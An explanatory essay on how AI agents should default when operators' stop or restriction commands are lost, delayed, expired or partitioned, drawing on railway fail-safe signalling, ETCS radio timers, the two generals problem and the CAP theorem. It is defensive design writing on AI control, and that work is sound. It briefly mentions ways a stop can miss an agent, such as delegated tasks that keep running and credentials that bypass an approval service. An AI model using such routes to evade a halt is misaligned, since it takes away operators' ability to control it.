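# Fail-safe defaults for AI agents when stop commands are delayed or lost

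## Stop commands, lost messages and the two possible defaults

A fail-safe default is the behaviour that a system falls back on when something it depends on stops working. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. One thing it depends on is its control link, the channel that carries an operator's commands to the agent or to the systems that enforce them. A halt is a command to stop acting altogether, and a restriction is a command that limits what the agent may do while it keeps working, for example by capping the payments it can make. Because either command can arrive late or never, designers have to decide beforehand whether the agent carries on or stops when nothing arrives. Railway engineers, computer-security researchers and designers of distributed databases all faced this decision before anyone built an AI agent, and most of the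 theory comes from them.

### How a command reaches an agent

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes from Willison the common short definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of this loop. The model plans the next step. The harness, an ordinary program, turns the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back as new input. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and access to outside services. Those services require proof that the caller may use them, so the tools also need credentials such as passwords, keys or tokens. The loop can run for many steps without waiting for a person, and Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that humans have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent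 goes wrong.

A model only produces text. To pay an invoice, the harness passes that text to a payment tool, which presents a credential that the bank accepts. A halt can take effect at several points in this process. The operator can write the order into the model's input, but then the halt depends on how the model responds. The operator can also end the loop in the harness, have a payment gateway refuse the payment, withdraw the credential, or cut the network or the power. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts such interventions into levels, from hardware up to software, and notes that whoever has technical control at a given level may not be the system's developer. Operators can impose a restriction at most of the same points, for example by setting a lower limit in the gateway or issuing a narrower credential.

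Some of these routes need no cooperation from the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation that invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents further down the chain, but news of the revocation still has to reach the system that checks the credentials. A stop can also miss work the agent has already set in motion. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may have delegated a task, scheduled one for later or launched a program that keeps running independently. A program may even start a task because the agent's regular signal has ceased, so whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first.

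A stop can also fail when the communication link works perfectly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) includes scenarios in which an agent acts before its principal can react, and others in which someone could and should have used a stop but did not.

### Four faults on the control link

Suppose an agent pays ten supplier invoices a minute. At noon the operator sends a stop command, but the control link has just gone down and will stay down for five minutes. The fault determines what happens to the command.

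A stop command is lost when the network drops it and nobody resends it. The agent then keeps paying 600 invoices an hour, even after the link recovers at 12:05, until somebody notices.

With delay, some component along the way holds the message and delivers it at 12:05, fifty payments late.

Expiry is less obvious. Engineers often put a time limit on a command so that an old order cannot take effect in a changed situation. If the halt was valid for two minutes, the receiver discards it at 12:05, even though every component has worked as designed. Expiry can also undo a restriction. A one-hour cap on payments lapses after an hour, and an operator who cannot reach the agent cannot renew it.

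A partition is a network break that leaves both sides running but unable to reach each other. If the operator issues a stop command during a partition, the operator's records may show the agent as halted while the local copy of the agent's permissions still shows them as valid. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), which proposes a central register of agents' permissions, allows for this divergence between the register and the agents' cached copies.

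To an agent, a delayed stop command and a lost one look mostly the same. Gilbert and Lynch note in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that, in practice, a message delayed for long enough may as well be lost. Worse, a broken link looks the same as a working one on which the operator has sent nothing, so an agent that waits for a stop command can't tell whether none was sent or one failed to arrive.

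### Fail closed and fail open

A component fails closed, like a shut gate, if it refuses further action when the control link or a check fails, and it fails open if it lets action continue. In electrical engineering the words have the opposite effect, because a closed circuit carries current and an open one does not. For example, a railway track circuit detects trains by a current through the rails, and the closed circuit lets a train run. If a wire snaps, the circuit opens and the signal turns red, which means the signal fails closed in the security sense.

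Neither term means "safe". An unpaid invoice can usually wait five minutes; a half-finished repair to a running system perhaps cannot.

The classic argument for refusing by default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Their paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, the system denies access unless specified conditions are met. They gave two reasons. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, and refusing access to those is safer. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let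 them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about users and files also applies to stop commands. A stop command works by exclusion, since the agent may act until an order arrives that forbids it. If the order is lost, the agent is still allowed to act, which is the kind of failure they described, and nothing looks unusual. They also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when authority changes. A network partition prevents that update.

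Their point about detection assumes that somebody is waiting for the refused action. An agent that stops paying invoices at two in the morning may sit idle until the staff arrive. They also recognised that when access is revoked while someone is using it, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but immediate withdrawal "may severely disrupt the user". They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that departs from one needs careful review but may well pass.

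### Why acknowledgements do not settle the matter

An obvious remedy for lost stop commands is to make the agent confirm each one. The two generals problem, which Gray introduced in 1978, shows the limits of confirmation. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a version in which two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

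General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know the message arrived, so A will not attack yet. B knows this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived. A will not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would not know whether that message arrived.

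Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to agree to attack. Zero messages are not enough, because B has never heard of the plan. Assume that *k* messages are not enough, and suppose that *k* + 1 were. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the intended receiver would then have to attack too. That means *k* messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption. The proof holds even on a night when every message gets through, because the possibility of loss is enough to prevent agreement.

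The invoice operator faces the generals' problem if a clerk is to take over the payments by hand, because no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both ends certain of the handover. If the clerk starts while the agent is still paying, suppliers will get their money twice, and if the agent stops but the clerk doesn't start, they won't get it at all.

An agent can obey a simple stop command as soon as it reads it, without being certain what the operator knows. If a single acknowledgement arrives, the operator knows that the command got through. Sending copies also helps if losses are independent. If the network drops one message in a hundred, all three copies of a command will be lost about once in a million attempts. During a network partition, losses are not independent because the partition blocks all three copies.

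Engineers can at least keep a missing acknowledgement from causing damage. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes a central service that must approve every outside effect of an agent's work and that gives each effect, such as one payment, its own identifier. An agent that receives no reply asks again with the same identifier, and the service returns its recorded decision instead of paying twice. The agent still has no answer until the connection returns.

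Halpern and Moses have a more general result about common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* reports that when message delivery is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. For stop commands, this means the operator and agent cannot agree on a rule for handling silence after it has begun, but designers can build the same rule into both beforehand.

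### Why a partition forces a choice

The CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, describes what a component can do while it is cut off. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch later proved it formally. They use consistency to mean that every server answers as though there were one central, up-to-date copy of the data. Availability means that every request eventually gets a response. Under the theorem, no service can guarantee both on a network that may lose messages. Researchers already knew of the underlying trade-off in the 1970s, according to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015).

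The proof needs only two servers, and it closely fits the case of the invoice agent. One server, in the operator's office, holds the current order. The other is the payment gateway beside the agent. At 12:02 the agent asks the gateway whether it may pay the next invoice. The operator may have withdrawn permission at noon or left it in place. While no message from the office gets through, the gateway cannot tell which happened, however long it waits. It can answer from its old copy of the order and risk being wrong, or it can give no answer until the link returns.

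Gilbert and Lynch add that the same problem can arise even when the network loses no messages, if there is no upper limit on how long a message may take. The gateway then has no sure way to tell a slow message from a partition, so a designer cannot promise that errors will occur only during partitions.

They place the theorem within a wider trade-off between safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. An agent that fails open preserves liveness but may make payments against orders, while one that fails closed follows its orders but gets nothing done. "Safety" is a technical term here that covers only the properties a designer has written down, so the theorem does not cover any harm from stopping that nobody wrote down.

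Salas applies the same reasoning to AI agents and argues that they should fail closed. An agent cut off from the central service may keep computing and queue its proposals, but it must not make payments, send messages or cause any other outside effect until it can reach the service again. Salas writes that letting agents act on remembered authority "trades a visible outage for silent institutional divergence". The argument assumes that no agent holds a credential that would let it bypass the service.

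### A message to stop, or a message to continue

An agent can run until it receives a stop command, or it can run only while it keeps receiving permission to continue. When messages are lost, delayed or blocked by a network partition, the first design keeps the agent running and the second stops it. Expiry has a different role in the second design, which relies on a lease, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it.

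Politicians are now calling for AI kill switches. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley describes both defaults. The first is one big switch that somebody has to throw to shut off a factory. For AI, Nitzberg suggests building a keep-alive signal into each data-centre chip: "Every minute, some message must come in", and without it the system does not operate.

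The two designs are more similar than they may seem. An agent that runs until it receives a stop command can fail closed only if something shows that the link is down, and the evidence for a working link is traffic on it. Making the agent stop when the link is silent therefore requires a regular signal. The agent then needs a message to continue, as in the other design.

The outcomes below are for the invoice agent when the link is down from noon to 12:05 and a fail-closed gateway reacts at once.

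| | The operator sent a halt at noon | The operator sent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Fifty invoices paid against orders by 12:05, and ten more for each further minute if the halt never arrives | Payments continue as intended |
| Fail closed | No invoices paid after noon | Fifty invoices held up for up to five minutes |

The lower right-hand cell is a false stop, a halt that nobody ordered and no hazard required. A real gateway would also need time to detect that the link is down. If it waits through one minute of silence before halting, up to ten invoices go out despite the stop command, and a false stop delays about forty invoices instead of fifty. When the link returns, the gateway has to receive the stop command before any new permission, or the payments will start again.

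The default also affects what the operator can do at 12:02, when no acknowledgement has come. If the agent fails open, the operator cannot tell whether it is still paying, and has to reach the bank or the machine by another route. If the agent and operator both follow the rule that payments stop after one minute without permission, the operator can stop sending permission and wait. The clerk can take over soon after 12:01, with some margin for clocks that disagree and payments already on their way to the bank, without any message crossing the broken link. The drawback is that the agent will also stop during outages when no clerk is coming to take over.

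## How railways made a lost signal mean stop

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed a railway signal that stayed clear until something set it to danger. In 1872 he patented one that stayed clear only while it received an electric current, and railways around the world still use that principle.

### Robinson's open and closed circuits

Railways keep trains apart by dividing a line into sections, called blocks, and admitting one train at a time to each. A signal at the entrance shows the driver whether the block is free. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) reprints Robinson's account of how he first made trains operate such a signal, at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. As a train entered the block, its wheels pressed a lever beside the track. The lever closed a circuit through a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet), which set the signal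 to danger and kept its own circuit closed. Farther on, the train pressed a second lever, which released the relay and returned the signal to clear.

Engineers call this an open-circuit system because the circuit normally carries no current. The railway company was content with it, but Robinson looked for weaknesses. If a train broke in two inside the block, the front half pressed the second lever and the signal showed all clear while the rear half was still in the block. A train that entered from a siding or from the far end never touched the first lever. If the line wire broke or the battery failed, every train's stop command was lost and the signal showed all clear.

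Robinson decided that every pair of wheels must control the signal over every inch of the block, and that the signal should fall to danger by gravity, with current needed only to hold it at clear. He wanted the rails to carry the current. That ruled out an open circuit, because wet ground conducts between the rails and would keep the circuit closed with or without a train.

So he reversed the arrangement. He insulated a stretch of track about a mile long from its neighbours, then connected a battery across the rails at one end and a relay across them at the other. When the block is empty, current runs along one rail, through the relay and back along the other rail. The relay's magnet holds a contact closed, and a second circuit through that contact holds the signal at clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles join the rails and give the current a much easier path than the relay. The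 relay loses its current and releases the contact, which opens the second circuit, and a counterweight swings the signal to danger.

Robinson demonstrated the closed circuit at a state fair in 1872, with the model track under several inches of water. Four years later, the Emperor of Brazil watched workers tear up a rail at a full-sized installation near Boston. The signal went to danger almost at once and stayed there until they put the rail back.

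### What each fault shows

| Event | Open circuit of 1870 | Closed circuit of 1872 |
|---|---|---|
| A train breaks in two and leaves its rear half in the block | Clear, once the front half reaches the second lever | Danger, because the remaining wheels still join the rails |
| A train enters from a siding | Clear | Danger |
| A connecting wire breaks | Clear | Danger, because no current reaches the relay |
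| The battery dies | Clear | Danger, for the same reason |
| A rail breaks | Clear, since the rails carry no current | Usually danger, because the break interrupts the current |
| Water or dirt lets current leak between the rails | Works normally | Danger, if too little current reaches the relay |

*Track circuits explained* (2019), by Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, adds blown fuses, loose connections and cable theft to the faults that stop trains in this way. It describes a track circuit as a system that detects the absence of a train. Current holding the relay up shows that the block is empty and that the wires, rails and battery are working. When the relay drops, the driver behind sees the same stop signal whether the cause is a train or a fault.

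The closed circuit also recovers by itself after a power cut. *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix to a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, compares it with "check-in/check-out" detection. Like Robinson's levers, that method registers a train as it enters a block and treats the block as occupied until the train is detected leaving. A power cut may erase that method's record of which blocks hold trains, and staff then have to locate every train before normal running can resume. Ordinary track circuits show every block as occupied during the power cut. When the power returns, they show which blocks actually hold trains, because they measure the track continuously and don't rely on a stored record.

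Some faults do leave the signal clear when a train is in the block. The American Railway Association lists poor contact between wheels and rails, stray current, and relay defects. Rust, ice or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so current still reaches the relay. Current leaking in from a neighbouring section can also keep the relay energised, even though the train has diverted the relay's own supply.

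When a track circuit in poor condition kept showing danger when no train was there, staff commonly added batteries until it worked again. The extra current got through the dirt and rust, but it also made it harder for a train to divert enough current from the relay to set the signal to danger. The association had no doubt that this practice caused many false clear signals.

### What makes a relay vital

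All this protection depends on the relay opening its contacts when the current stops. Signal engineers call equipment "vital" if it must be extremely unlikely to fail dangerously, and the track relay is the classic example.

According to *Automatic Train Control Technology*, such a relay stands upright so that the weight of its moving part, the armature, pulls the contacts apart, because a return spring might fail to. At least one contact in each pair contains carbon, because two metal contacts can weld together under a heavy current and stay closed. The relay must also release when the current falls below a defined value, called the drop-away current, so a train can release it without cutting the current to zero.

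The drop-away value is lower than the value needed to lift the relay. A common American type in 1922 picked up at 0.2 volts and released at 0.1 volts in mild weather. At 0°F it did not release until the voltage fell to 0.085 volts, so a train with poor wheel contact was more likely to go undetected.

The circuits beyond the relay must be wired so that its dropped state produces the restrictive signal. The green lamp is powered through contacts that close only when the relay is up, and the red lamp through contacts that close when it has dropped. If the green lamp burns out, the signal goes dark, and drivers must treat a dark signal as red.

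*Fail Safe* (Hadaway, 1967), a paper for Britain's signal engineers, tests this logic with a circuit that a designer might draw to save electricity. Because a signal shows green most of the time, the relay is energised only to show red. A single broken wire would then produce a false green, and Hadaway, who worked for London Transport, called the circuit quite impracticable. Its one advantage over the standard closed circuit is that a stray current would turn the signal red. The closed circuit protects against broken wires and lost power, which are common, but a stray current, which is rarer, can make it show a false green. London Transport spent heavily to prevent this, enclosing signal wires in earthed metal sheaths so that a wire touching another circuit would blow a fuse before it could keep a relay energised.

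US law has turned the design into a general rule. The Code of Federal Regulations requires every control circuit that affects the safety of train operation to follow the closed-circuit principle. *Principle, closed circuit* (1968) defines this as the use of a normally energised circuit which, when interrupted, puts whatever it controls into its most restrictive condition. For electronic equipment, which has no armature to fall, *State, most restrictive* (1984) defines the most restrictive state as the one equivalent to a track relay without current.

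Oehler (1967), in *Continental Practice and Policy on Fail Safe*, showed British engineers a photograph of a silver-to-carbon contact that lightning had welded, with the armature stuck in the raised position. The Office of Technology Assessment's later appendix describes carbon contacts as impossible to weld, which the photograph contradicts, and treats the relay's dangerous failure rate as zero for practical purposes.

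Oehler, whose company made signalling equipment in Switzerland, preferred to assume that a relay could stick and to check it during every working cycle. In the Swiss method, each step in moving a set of points (the movable rails at a junction) starts only when a relay has confirmed the step before. A continuous indication must switch off once per cycle to prove that it still can. The same idea can protect a train from a stuck track relay. If the relay fails to drop as a train passes into the next block, the signal there does not return to danger. The circuits then hold the signal behind at danger, which keeps the train protected and makes the fault visible. In the discussion that followed, though, Oehler admitted that the Swiss did not routinely check their track circuits, since nobody had shown that the relay could stick.

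### Right-side and wrong-side failures

A right-side failure leaves a system more restrictive than necessary, as when a signal shows red in front of an empty block, while a wrong-side failure leaves it more permissive than is safe. In the invoice example, the false stop is a right-side failure, and payments made contrary to instructions are a wrong-side one.

Hadaway reports that in 1965 American railroads, with roughly 172,000 miles of track, recorded 28,082 signal failures that wrongly restricted trains and 52 that wrongly told them to proceed, a ratio of about 540 to one. The true ratio was probably less favourable, because a false green, like any wrongly granted permission, is easier to overlook than a false red. Even so, the figures show that good design can make the large majority of failures restrictive, but not all of them.

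Moving the balance further has a price. On London's Victoria Line, whose trains would drive themselves, Hadaway's team replaced each safety relay with a pair. Both had to close before current could pass. Suppose that a relay sticks closed once in a million operations and fails to close once in a thousand, and that the two relays fail independently. These rates are invented, but they show the trade:

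| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong-side failure | Chance of a right-side failure |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two in series (both must close) | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Two in parallel (either may close) | About 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Wiring the two relays in series makes the dangerous failure far rarer but doubles the nuisance failures, while wiring them in parallel does the reverse. The trillion-to-one figure also holds only if someone repairs a stuck relay before its partner sticks too, so the Victoria Line circuits compared each pair and sounded an alarm in the control room when one relay stayed up.

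Hadaway justified the extra relay by arguing that nobody would watch an automatic line the way drivers and signalmen had watched earlier ones. They used to notice malfunctioning equipment and report it before it caused an accident.

### Brakes that need pressure to stay off

A red signal stops a train only if the driver sees it and brakes, so Hadaway regarded only the trainstop, or something equivalent, as fully fail-safe. A trainstop is an arm beside the track that a spring raises whenever the signal is red. If a train passes, the arm strikes a lever on the train that applies the brakes. The brakes also depend on a command, which must travel from the engine to the last carriage.

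On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a steep gradient outside Armagh, in what is now Northern Ireland. It had a continuous brake, which the driver could apply to every carriage through a pipe. The engine applied the brake by drawing air out of the pipe, so a carriage disconnected from the engine could not use this brake. The crew decided to take the train over the summit in two parts, so they uncoupled the rear carriages and relied on the hand brake in the guard's van and stones under the wheels to hold them. As the front part started, it rolled back slightly and nudged the rear part, which ran away down the hill and hit the following train, killing about eighty people.

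Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act that summer. *The Law of Stop* notes that it allowed the Board of Trade, the department responsible for railways, to order continuous brakes on passenger trains. The brakes had to be "self-applying", meaning that they came on without a command if anything interrupted the connection along the train. The Act also let the Board impose block working, which requires a check that the line ahead is clear before a train enters it. The second train at Armagh had left after a fixed interval of time, without that check.

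A self-applying brake already existed. In 1869 George Westinghouse had introduced an air brake that worked by sending compressed air from the engine to a brake cylinder on each carriage, so a burst hose meant no brakes. His automatic brake of 1872 uses the same pipe the other way round:

1. A compressor on the engine fills the pipe with air, and the pipe fills a small reservoir on every carriage.
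2. A valve on each carriage compares the pressure in the pipe with the pressure in the reservoir. While the pipe pressure is up, the valve keeps the brakes released.
3. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The valve on each carriage senses the fall and admits air from the reservoir to the brake cylinder, which presses the brake blocks against the wheels.
4. If a coupling breaks and the hose parts, the pipe empties in both directions, and both halves of the train brake.

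With this brake, the rear carriages at Armagh would have braked as soon as the crew parted the hose. Pressure in the pipe, like current in the rails, acts as continuous permission to keep moving. The similarity also seems to have had commercial value. Westinghouse and associates bought control of Robinson's signal company in about 1880, according to *William Robinson and the track circuit* (Roma, 2022).

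Both devices can fail when something keeps the current or pressure up. A stray current can keep a relay up even when it should drop. A leak or break anywhere in the brake pipe applies the brakes, but a blockage does not. If somebody leaves a valve closed halfway along the train, the carriages behind it keep their pressure when the driver brakes. The brakes also rely on stored air, which slowly leaks away, so a train left standing for long needs hand brakes too.

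### A rule for silence

Railways applied the same principle to their staff. If a train broke down between signals, its crew had to warn the next train with detonators, small explosive charges clipped to the rail that went off under its wheels. *The Law of Stop* describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile unless he came to a signal box first. He laid one detonator at a quarter of a mile, one at half a mile and three more at the far end. The company required drivers, guards and gatekeepers, among others, to carry detonators on duty, so anyone likely to be near an obstruction could stop a train.

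A driver who set off an explosive charge on the track had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the rule book, the absence of any further signal "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". This kept the driver from taking silence as permission. The driver knew from the explosion that something was wrong, but not what or where, and the person who had laid the charge might be far away or hurt.

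However, it applied only after a first message had arrived. If the guard had not yet walked back far enough, the next driver heard nothing and carried on at full speed, as with Robinson's levers when the wire was broken. As trains grew faster, the guard had to walk farther, which made this weakness more serious. One of the detonator's successors, the track circuit operating clip, removes the weakness wherever there is a track circuit. A crew member clips a wire across the two rails, which cuts off the current to the relay. The relay drops as if a train were standing there, and the signals protecting the block go to danger. The crew no longer has to get a warning through to anyone, because trains may enter the block only while the relay receives current.

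### The two premises

The rule that a lost signal means stop depends on a stopped train usually being safe. The train stays on its rails, and its wheels keep the signal behind it at danger. Hadaway distinguished railways from aviation on this basis, since an aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping it. Aircraft designers therefore need duplicate systems that keep working after a failure.

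The discussion of Hadaway's paper included a less obvious exception. R. J. Post had moved from railway signalling to safety work on particle accelerators, where a person in the beam must not receive more than a set dose of radiation. The equipment measures the dose by adding up the current from a detector. A dead detector produces no current, so its output is the same as if the beam were harmless. Post's solution was to use several detectors and check that they agreed.

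Stopping has drawbacks even on railways. When a track circuit fails, Network Rail can usually keep some trains moving past it by manual methods, at reduced speed. E. A. Rogers, another speaker in the 1967 discussion, pointed out that these methods depend on people and are less safe than relying on the equipment, so a design that produces too many right-side failures creates a hazard. Stopping has also directly endangered the passengers on some trains.

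The other premise is that physics can make the dangerous failure rare. Gravity does not wear out, and a wire breaks far more often than it picks up a stray current. Because the parts are simple, engineers can list nearly all the ways they fail and make most of those failures end in a stop.

Signal engineers were careful about how much safety they claimed for such designs. Hadaway defined "fail safe" as a quality of design that "under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic". Lieutenant-Colonel McNaughton, a government railway inspector, wanted the definition to promise only an acceptable standard of safety. He mentioned a recent derailment in which several small insulation faults had together moved a set of points under a train. J. F. H. Tyler said that no apparatus was absolutely safe and that the designer's skill lay in reducing the risk. A. A. Cardani proposed the term "fail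 to safety" for a design whose failures are as likely as possible to leave it in its least unsafe condition.

H. H. Ogilvy wanted engineers to state the chance of a wrong-side failure as a number, as other industries did. Hadaway replied that failure rates measured elsewhere would not hold on a railway, where equipment has to last thirty years in vibration and dirt, and that a formula could not replace judgement. Oehler added that engineers could not use a probability to predict when a failure would happen, and that it could happen that same day.

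Oehler's standard had two parts. A failure may only withhold permission, never grant it, and every failure must reveal itself by withholding a permission that staff would otherwise expect. The second part is needed because a fault that goes unnoticed can later combine with another. Oehler conceded that the method still relies on luck for a short time, since nothing else must go wrong while a signalman works around the first fault by hand. That risk is much smaller than the risk of trusting that no part will ever fail.

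Electronics weaken the physical premise. A relay contact is either open or closed, but Oehler warned that a failed semiconductor can take on any resistance, and that some memory circuits come back from a power cut in an arbitrary state. An axle counter, for example, is an electronic alternative to the track circuit. It counts axles into and out of a block and reports the block empty when the count returns to zero. If the part of the counter that stores eights has failed, a train with twelve axles registers as four, and the counter reports the block empty after four axles have left, while eight are still inside.

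Nothing in the device falls under its own weight when that happens, so the designers had to add a test. When the counter reaches zero, it steps back to 255, the highest number it can hold, and then forward to zero again. Each step forces every stage to switch, and the counter reports the block clear only if all of them do. Software has the same problem, because a cached permission stays in force when the control link fails unless the designers have built something that removes it.

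## Radio train control: limited permission, timers and emergency stops

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a signalling standard meant to replace Europe's many national systems. At level 2, a control centre commands trains by radio. Losing the radio link doesn't withdraw a train's permission to move, as losing the current in a track circuit does, because the computer on the train still holds the last permission it received. ETCS therefore sets a distance limit on every permission before sending it, and can also set a time limit.

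The radio is an ordinary digital network, currently GSM-R, a mobile network for railways with a successor due in the 2030s, according to Hofer, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) in *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems*. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) reports that GSM-R uses the internet's standard protocols when it sends data in packets. Messages can therefore arrive late or not at all, as they can for an AI agent.

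### One train and its authority

A train about to leave a station reports its position to the radio block centre, the computer that commands trains in its area, and requests a movement authority. This is permission to run only as far as a stated point, called the end of authority. *Semantic Support for Log Analysis of Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2014) describes how the centre collects the positions of all trains on the line, works out how far this one may go and sends the authority. The track up to the end of authority is then reserved for the train.

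The on-board computer next calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point that still lets the train stop in time. If the brakes slow the train at a constant rate *a*, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the end is √(2*ad*). At 0.7 metres per second squared, a plausible illustrative figure, a train doing 160 km/h must start braking about 1,410 metres before the end. At 80 km/h it needs a quarter of that distance.

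Real braking curves also depend on the train's brake characteristics, length and acceleration, and on possible errors in its measured speed and position (European Union Agency for Railways, ERA, 2022). The computer corrects its estimate of the train's position whenever the train passes a balise, an electronic beacon fixed between the rails. openETCS's *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* distinguishes the curve that the train follows under emergency braking from the curve at which the computer must intervene, which lies earlier on the track because brakes take time to build up force.

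Slippery rails are harder to allow for because the computer cannot measure the grip on track the train hasn't reached. *Signal*, a standard of Sweden's national transport administration, let drivers change the value for grip (Wåhlander, 2015), but DB Netz's settings for the German rail network did not (*Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS*, 2022).

On a normal journey the centre extends the authority before the train meets its braking curve, so the driver does not need to slow down. If no extension arrives, the permitted speed falls towards zero as the train nears the end of its authority. The driver should then brake. The computer, which can apply the brakes but not the power, will brake if the driver does not.

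This part of ETCS fails closed even if nobody detects that the radio has failed, because the effect on the train is the same whether an extension is lost, late or deliberately withheld.

Measurement errors could halt a train well short of a platform, so the computer may allow a fixed low speed, called the release speed, near the end of the train's permission. The release speed was 40 km/h on German level 2 lines in 2022 and 15 km/h in the Swedish standard. A driver who fails to brake can pass the end at that speed before the computer applies the emergency brake. At 40 km/h and the same braking rate, the train would need nearly 90 metres to stop, so engineers need spare track beyond the end.

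### Taking permission back

Shortening an authority is harder than extending it. In normal operation the centre can only propose an earlier end, which the on-board computer accepts if the train can still stop there. The centre must keep the entire original route reserved until the acceptance arrives. If the radio loses the acceptance, the train stops at the new end and the track beyond it stays empty and reserved. The two sides then disagree about where the authority ends, as in the two generals problem, but the disagreement leaves track unused rather than putting two trains on it.

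Timers let the centre recover that track without a reply. The centre can divide an authority into sections and attach a timer to each. According to the *Section timer* entry in ERA's official glossary, when the timer reaches a value set by the trackside equipment, the section is no longer available and the authority shrinks accordingly.

Suppose a train has permission to cross a junction within three minutes but is held at a platform by a jammed door. After three minutes, the train's own computer removes the junction from its permitted route. The trackside equipment waits a little longer, to allow for differences between clocks and for a train already too close to stop, and can then send another train across. No message has to get through at the moment of handover, just as none does when the clerk takes over the invoices.

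### When the radio goes quiet

A movement authority may extend many kilometres ahead, and a train that has lost contact could run that whole distance before stopping. ETCS therefore has a separate time limit, T_NVCONTACT, which ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines as the maximum time without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts.

DB Netz's table defines the same limit more precisely, as the maximum time since the centre created the last message received. Under a 40-second limit, if a message spends 30 seconds in transit, the next one must arrive within 10 seconds. If the timer restarted at each arrival instead, the link would appear healthy as long as messages kept arriving, however old they were. Measuring from when the message was created prevents this, provided that the on-board computer can relate the centre's timestamps to its own clock.

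A second setting, M_NVCONTACT, determines what happens when the limit passes. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, gives three options:

- A train trip applies the emergency brake until the train stands still. The driver and signaller then follow a set procedure before it moves again.
- A service brake application uses the ordinary brake. The computer releases it if a new, consistent message arrives, or when the train has stopped.
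- With no reaction, the train continues under the authority it already has.

If the service brake has stopped the train and no new authority has arrived, the computer shortens the existing authority to the train's current position. The train then needs a new authority to leave, even if the old one extended several kilometres further.

The infrastructure manager chooses these settings, which are part of a larger set called national values. Germany used 40 seconds and the service brake in 2022, while Sweden's 2015 standard specified 100 seconds, also with the service brake. Either country may have changed its values since. The *National Values Standard* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, describes such values as a way to meet an area's performance and safety requirements. A shorter limit reduces how far trains can run without contact, but it also stops them for brief radio faults.

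SUBSET-026, the system specification for ETCS, lets each country choose whether trains fail closed when radio messages stop arriving, and "no reaction" is one of the permitted settings. The end of authority, the point where a train's permission to move runs out, is not optional in the same way. If a country chooses no reaction, its trains still stop at that point, but not soon after the radio fails.

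National values remain valid until the train receives new ones, often at a border (ERA, 2023). A train that missed the new values would keep the previous country's time limit, however long ago it had left that country.

### How far a train runs during a timeout

A train travelling at 160 km/h covers about 44.4 metres each second, so it travels about 890 metres during a 20-second timeout before braking begins. At the illustrative braking rate, it needs another 1,410 metres to stop. It therefore comes to rest about 2,300 metres from where it was when the centre created the last message.

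The table applies the national settings to the same train, with 5,000 metres of authority left at that moment. It leaves out the time the brakes take to build up and the safety margins in a real braking curve.

| Limit on silence | Distance before braking | Stopping point | Authority left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (example) | 890 m | 2,300 m | 2,700 m |
| 40 seconds (Germany, 2022) | 1,780 m | 3,190 m | 1,810 m |
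| 100 seconds (Sweden, 2015) | 3,590 m | 5,000 m | None |
| No reaction | 3,590 m | 5,000 m | None |

The last two rows match because the train reaches its braking curve after about 81 seconds, before the Swedish limit expires. But with 15 kilometres of authority, the Swedish setting would stop the train after about 5,850 metres, while a train with no reaction would use all 15 kilometres.

### Emergency stops

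If the centre has to stop a train at once, for example because a lorry has hit a bridge, it can send one of two kinds of emergency stop. An unconditional stop trips the train wherever it is. A conditional stop names a place, and if the train has not yet reached it, the train's authority now ends there and the computer brakes as hard as necessary. If the train has already passed that place, the computer rejects the message, because stopping might keep the train in the danger it was about to leave.

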